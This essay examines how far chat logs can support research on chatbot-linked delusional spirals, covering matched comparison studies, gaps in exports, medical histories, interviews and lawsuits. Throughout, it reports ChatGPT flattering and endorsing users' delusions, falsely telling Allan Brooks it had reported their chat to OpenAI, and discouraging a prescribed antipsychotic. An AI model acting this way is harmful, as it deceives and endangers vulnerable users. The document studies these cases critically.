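The missing study would run the same classifier on complete logs from people who had delusional spirals and from people who used the same model, in the same month and for just as long, without coming to harm. Researchers could match the two groups closely using the model names and timestamps in ChatGPT exports. Matching by month may be too coarse, since OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic April 2025 update within days.

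Researchers would also need to match the conversations by topic. The best comparison for Brooks would be someone who spent weeks developing a home-made theory with ChatGPT in May 2025 and either dropped it or kept it as a hobby. Such people may be hard to find. The 300 users in *Bowling with ChatGPT* show that people will donate exports of ordinary chats, but presumably few of them chatted for 14 hours a day. Novelists and programmers might provide long enough logs, though on other topics.

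OpenAI could find suitable conversations much more easily. It could run the classifiers on ordinary conversations without an employee reading them, as it did in its earlier study. Outside researchers could run the same classifiers on the donated harmful logs.

To decide that a log is harmless, the researchers would have to interview the user and, with the user's permission, someone who knows the user well. Asking whether the user was satisfied isn't enough. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and someone who still believes in a false discovery would presumably be delighted with the conversation that produced it.

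Matching logs by length can understate the difference between spirals and ordinary use. If flattery keeps people talking, long harmless logs will also contain a lot of it. A second comparison could avoid this by using only the first 100 messages of each spiral and of ordinary conversations at least that long.

Nineteen logs in each group would probably be too few. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the rate of empathetic messages varied between participants with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points. If agreement varies as much, the estimated difference between two groups of 19 would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Detecting a true difference of ten points 80% of the time would require roughly 150 users in each group.

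People who don't know which logs ended badly should label a sample from both groups. Otherwise, a classifier that wrongly flags neutral replies in gushing conversations could by itself create a difference in rates between the groups.

The most informative messages would be those sent before the user first wrote anything delusional. If the chatbot was already flattering future spirallers more than it flattered the comparison group, it can't have been echoing delusions they had not yet expressed. These users might still have invited the flattery, for example by asking leading questions, so the researchers would need to compare replies to similar messages. A difference that appeared only later would be much harder to interpret, because a chatbot that just echoes its users would also agree more with a user who had become deluded.

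## What a log leaves out

Matching harmful logs with ordinary ones would not recover information missing from both. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that logs often cover only part of a person's chatbot use, and they had no official diagnoses for their 19 users. Companies could supply some of the missing information, such as the exact model version, but the rest concerns events that happened offline.

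### Gaps in an export

ChatGPT bases its replies on more than the visible conversation. Users can write custom instructions that apply to every chat, and the service can store memories about them. An analyst who has only the messages may mistake flattery that the user requested for flattery that everyone gets. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had this problem with a patient's transcript. They found no request for highly supportive replies, but he could have made one in a separate chat they could not see.

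Missing memories can also make the chatbot look like the source of the user's idea. If a user invents a theory in one chat and ChatGPT mentions it at the start of the next, someone who has only the second chat will conclude that ChatGPT raised it first.

OpenAI also gives ChatGPT a system prompt, hidden instructions that the company can change at any time. If the replies become more cautious overnight, the cause could be a new prompt, a new version of the model or something the user wrote. The log records only the last of these. An export includes the model's name, but one name can cover several versions, including the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025. For nine of the 19 users, Moore and colleagues could not identify even the model.

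Exports omit deleted chats. They keep regenerated replies, but a PDF or pasted transcript may show only the version the user settled on. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's theory 30% of the time, and the user regenerates each reply until it does. Each endorsement would take 3.3 attempts on average, but the transcript would show agreement every time. The chatbot would look more than three times as agreeable as it was, and readers couldn't see that the user had selected the replies. Deleting the chats in which the chatbot disagreed would have a similar effect, while deleting embarrassing chats might make the spiral look milder.

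A ChatGPT export contains nothing from other services. Brooks's belief collapsed after he consulted Gemini, but a reader of his ChatGPT history would know about the consultation only from what he told ChatGPT. If he had not mentioned it, he would seem to have changed his mind by himself. The export also lacks his best friend's encouraging text message, so ChatGPT may look like his only supporter.

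### What a medical history adds

Clinicians can find out some of what happened offline. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, Ms. A, who had never had psychosis or mania. She had depression, generalised anxiety disorder and ADHD, and took an antidepressant and 40 mg a day of methylphenidate, a stimulant. She started using ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o at the time, after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call.

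Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed online traces of his life and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her.

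Someone who read only the chat would see a grieving woman and a chatbot that encouraged her. The timestamps would show that she was up all night, but not that she had already lost a night's sleep or was taking a stimulant. She also described a longstanding tendency towards magical thinking. Pierre and colleagues list all of these as possible contributors, but conclude from the chats that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role". Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist whom Live Science consulted as an outside expert, doubted that the chatbot was the only cause, which is consistent with their conclusion.

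Her relapse three months later is even harder to attribute. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, she had gone back to ChatGPT, and she had slept little because of air travel. ChatGPT had also switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". According to Pierre and colleagues, the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which supports the view that chatbot use may be coincidental in some of these illnesses.

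In this case study, Pierre and colleagues say they reviewed the patient's "extensive chatlogs" from before her first admission, and they quote from them. Moore and colleagues nevertheless state that the study did not analyse her transcripts. They may have meant that it did not code or count messages. Pierre and colleagues don't mention a similar review for the second admission, so it is unclear how they know that ChatGPT gave her little encouragement then.

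Shah and Morrin's patient, a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights. He told ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, that he had "cracked the code", and asked whether he had created a parallel universe. ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, it told him that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". ChatGPT had also treated Brooks's doubts as a point in his favour.

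Having both the transcript and the medical notes lets an analyst connect a chatbot's reply to a consequence in this case. In the transcript, ChatGPT discourages the use of olanzapine, an antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed in the emergency department. The notes record that the patient declined it and cited advice from a chatbot. The connection still depends on his own explanation. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had been using were the more likely cause of his illness. The hospital barred him from ChatGPT and he improved, but he was also taking olanzapine, sleeping normally and staying off drugs, so his improvement doesn't show how much the chatbot had contributed to his illness.

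Medical records have the opposite gap. The Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 of the 28 had a history of taking psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 did too. Unless doctors had only just prescribed the medication, most of the 17 had mental health problems before their first psychotic episode.

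Bergson and colleagues sorted the cases into the four roles that Torous and colleagues distinguish. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none (one case fitted no role). They probably found no co-author cases because co-authorship is visible mainly in the conversation itself, which medical notes rarely reproduce. They call for studies that include chat logs.

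López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist and co-author of the report on Ms. A, hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis. He also says a log full of messages may be misleading, because heavy chatbot use could be a symptom rather than a cause. One of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania. Treatment records could help by showing whether other symptoms came first.

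### What people say afterwards

Interviews can reveal motives and consequences that users never typed. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each with people from an online community for those who had been through a spiral. The study began in November 2025 and had 15 participants by April 2026, but the published findings cover only the first nine.

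Participants often began with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. Several came to see the chatbot as sentient, and some became romantically attached to it without intending to. A log could show all of this, but it would be less likely to show why the collaboration appealed so much. One participant called it a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen, and to be discovered", and the researchers also quote the phrase "midlife crisis". A user in the middle of a supposed breakthrough has little reason to describe it that way.

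The interviews also cover how people acted on their beliefs. Some publicised their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents, and Yang and colleagues report lost sleep, financial losses and strained relationships. A user may mention a patent application in a message, but the log can't show whether they filed it or what it cost. The logs also leave out participants' lives after the spiral. One took up activities unrelated to technology, and another would not give up chatbots because they were too useful for work.

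These are recollections from people who now regard the experience as a spiral. The participant who said the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity" may have learned that explanation from the community afterwards. Interviews are better evidence than logs of what people left unsaid, but not of what they thought at the time, for which logs are better.

Moore and colleagues report that interviews with many of their 19 users corroborated the logs, but they don't say exactly how many or how they compared the interviews with the logs. Agreement between the two makes it less likely that a user was role-playing or invented the events. It is weaker evidence for the details, because people who have reread their logs may remember the log instead of the event.

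In the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, relatives and other people close to the user mentioned loss of insight more often than users did, by 38 percentage points. Morrin and colleagues point out that people who lack insight are poorly placed to report it. However, 55% of users reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of the accounts by others. The form for those others had no question about diagnoses, so they may have left out a history they knew about.

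### Who controls the record

Researchers see only the logs that survivors are willing to let strangers read, plus a few that relatives hand over. Etienne Brisson first looked for cases by messaging people who had posted on Reddit about such experiences. He told WAER (2026) that about ten of the first 25 replied, and that six of those replies involved a death or hospitalisation. The moderators of his group later invited researchers and journalists to meet members who wanted to share their stories. Milder cases, and people who lost interest in their theory, are unlikely to turn up this way.

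Companies know which model version and system prompt produced a reply, and whether an automatic system flagged the conversation, but none of the analysed logs included this information. OpenAI also has staff who read some chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. A user's export would not show whether one of these reviewers had seen the conversation during a spiral.

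Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harmful cases with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They also want the data to include borderline cases, in which worrying use did not lead to reported harm. These cases would be particularly valuable because people who came to no harm rarely donate their logs.

### Disputes over quotation and access

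Lawsuits have led to disputes over control of the chat record. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself, and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, according to The Decoder. OpenAI replies that the complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It says it supplied that context in its response, limited the sensitive evidence it quoted publicly, and gave the court the transcripts under seal.

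The family and OpenAI have each chosen which passages of the transcripts to quote. Sealing the full transcripts protects the dead teenager's privacy, but it also means that only the court and the parties can check those choices and judge whether the context OpenAI provides changes the meaning of the family's extracts.

OpenAI also uses the log as a source of medical history. According to Bloomberg Law, the company argues that Raine told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it. OpenAI contends that a "full reading" of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, but the chats could not show this, because ChatGPT could have made those thoughts worse even if they began earlier.

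The dispute in the Soelberg case is over access to the complete chat history. The estate of Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, says in its complaint that OpenAI cites a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason for withholding it, according to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*. The family accuses the company of hiding the chats to protect itself. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper citing Ars Technica, reports that OpenAI would not respond to the accusation or explain why it had not shared the logs.

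OpenAI argues in one case that fairness requires the whole transcript, but it has not given the whole transcript to the plaintiffs in the other. The two positions are technically compatible, because filing chats under seal is different from handing them to an opponent, and the account belonged to Soelberg, not to the mother whose estate is suing. But the estate would struggle to answer a charge of selective quotation without seeing the rest of the chats.

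The two cases also show how either side can use a medical history. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a 56-year-old Connecticut man, evidently Soelberg, who had misused alcohol and previously attempted suicide. OpenAI cites Raine's earlier difficulties to argue that ChatGPT was not the cause. Fortune reports that the Adams estate describes Soelberg as already mentally unstable and argues that he therefore encountered GPT-4o "at the most dangerous possible moment".

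A California court has since brought a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding, according to OpenAI, and the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. That proceeding could lead to common rules about who may see complete logs, at least among the parties.

### Privacy and repeating the analysis

A long log can identify people even after their names are removed. The word Chronoarithmics would still identify Allan Brooks to anyone who had read about him in the newspaper. Other users reveal themselves through combinations of details, such as a job, a home town and a child's age. A log of 100,000 messages may contain thousands of such details, many about relatives who never agreed to take part in research. A reader could also match the text to news stories about some of the 19 users.

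Moore and colleagues therefore removed identifying details before their analysis and will not release the full logs. They have published their codes, their software and Gemini's labels. Other researchers can use the labels to recalculate the published rates, but they can't read most of the messages to check whether the labels are right. This matters most for codes with many doubtful flags, such as grand significance. DelusionEval's anonymised excerpts, available under an agreement, allow some checking, but not of how a whole spiral developed. Morrin and colleagues withhold the written accounts but will consider requests for the coded data.

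Donors can avoid this problem by giving the same log to a second team. Brooks gave his to the newspaper, Adler and his own lawyers. If other donors agreed, a new team could label a sample of their messages under the same privacy rules and publish only how often its labels differed from the original ones.

### What one log can support

One log can prove that a chatbot did something at least once. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, which it could not do, so the claim that ChatGPT never misrepresents its abilities is false. The claim that a chatbot in a delusional spiral only ever agrees is also false, because ChatGPT told Ms. A that it could never replace her brother.

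A log can prove what a chatbot said only if the log is authentic. Anyone can edit an exported text file, and eight of the 19 logs were PDFs or word-processor documents. The reporting and interviews make it unlikely that anyone invented a whole log, but they can't verify every sentence. The company's own copy could settle a dispute over the wording of a reply.

Missing chats weaken claims about what a chatbot never did much more than claims about what it did. ChatGPT told Brooks he was "not even remotely crazy", and finding more of his chats would not change that. But a single deleted chat could disprove the claim that it never told a user to see a doctor. A log may also leave out custom instructions or memories that affected a reply. Without them, the log proves that the chatbot can behave this way, but not that it does so by default.

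A single log also can't show how many users have the same experience. If a researcher picked one ChatGPT user at random and found a certain behaviour in that person's log, the 95% confidence interval for the share of users affected would run from 2.5% to 100%. Brooks's log is even less informative about prevalence, because reporters chose it for what happened in it. Adding 18 more logs chosen for the same reason would show that the behaviour was not peculiar to Brooks, but not how common it was.
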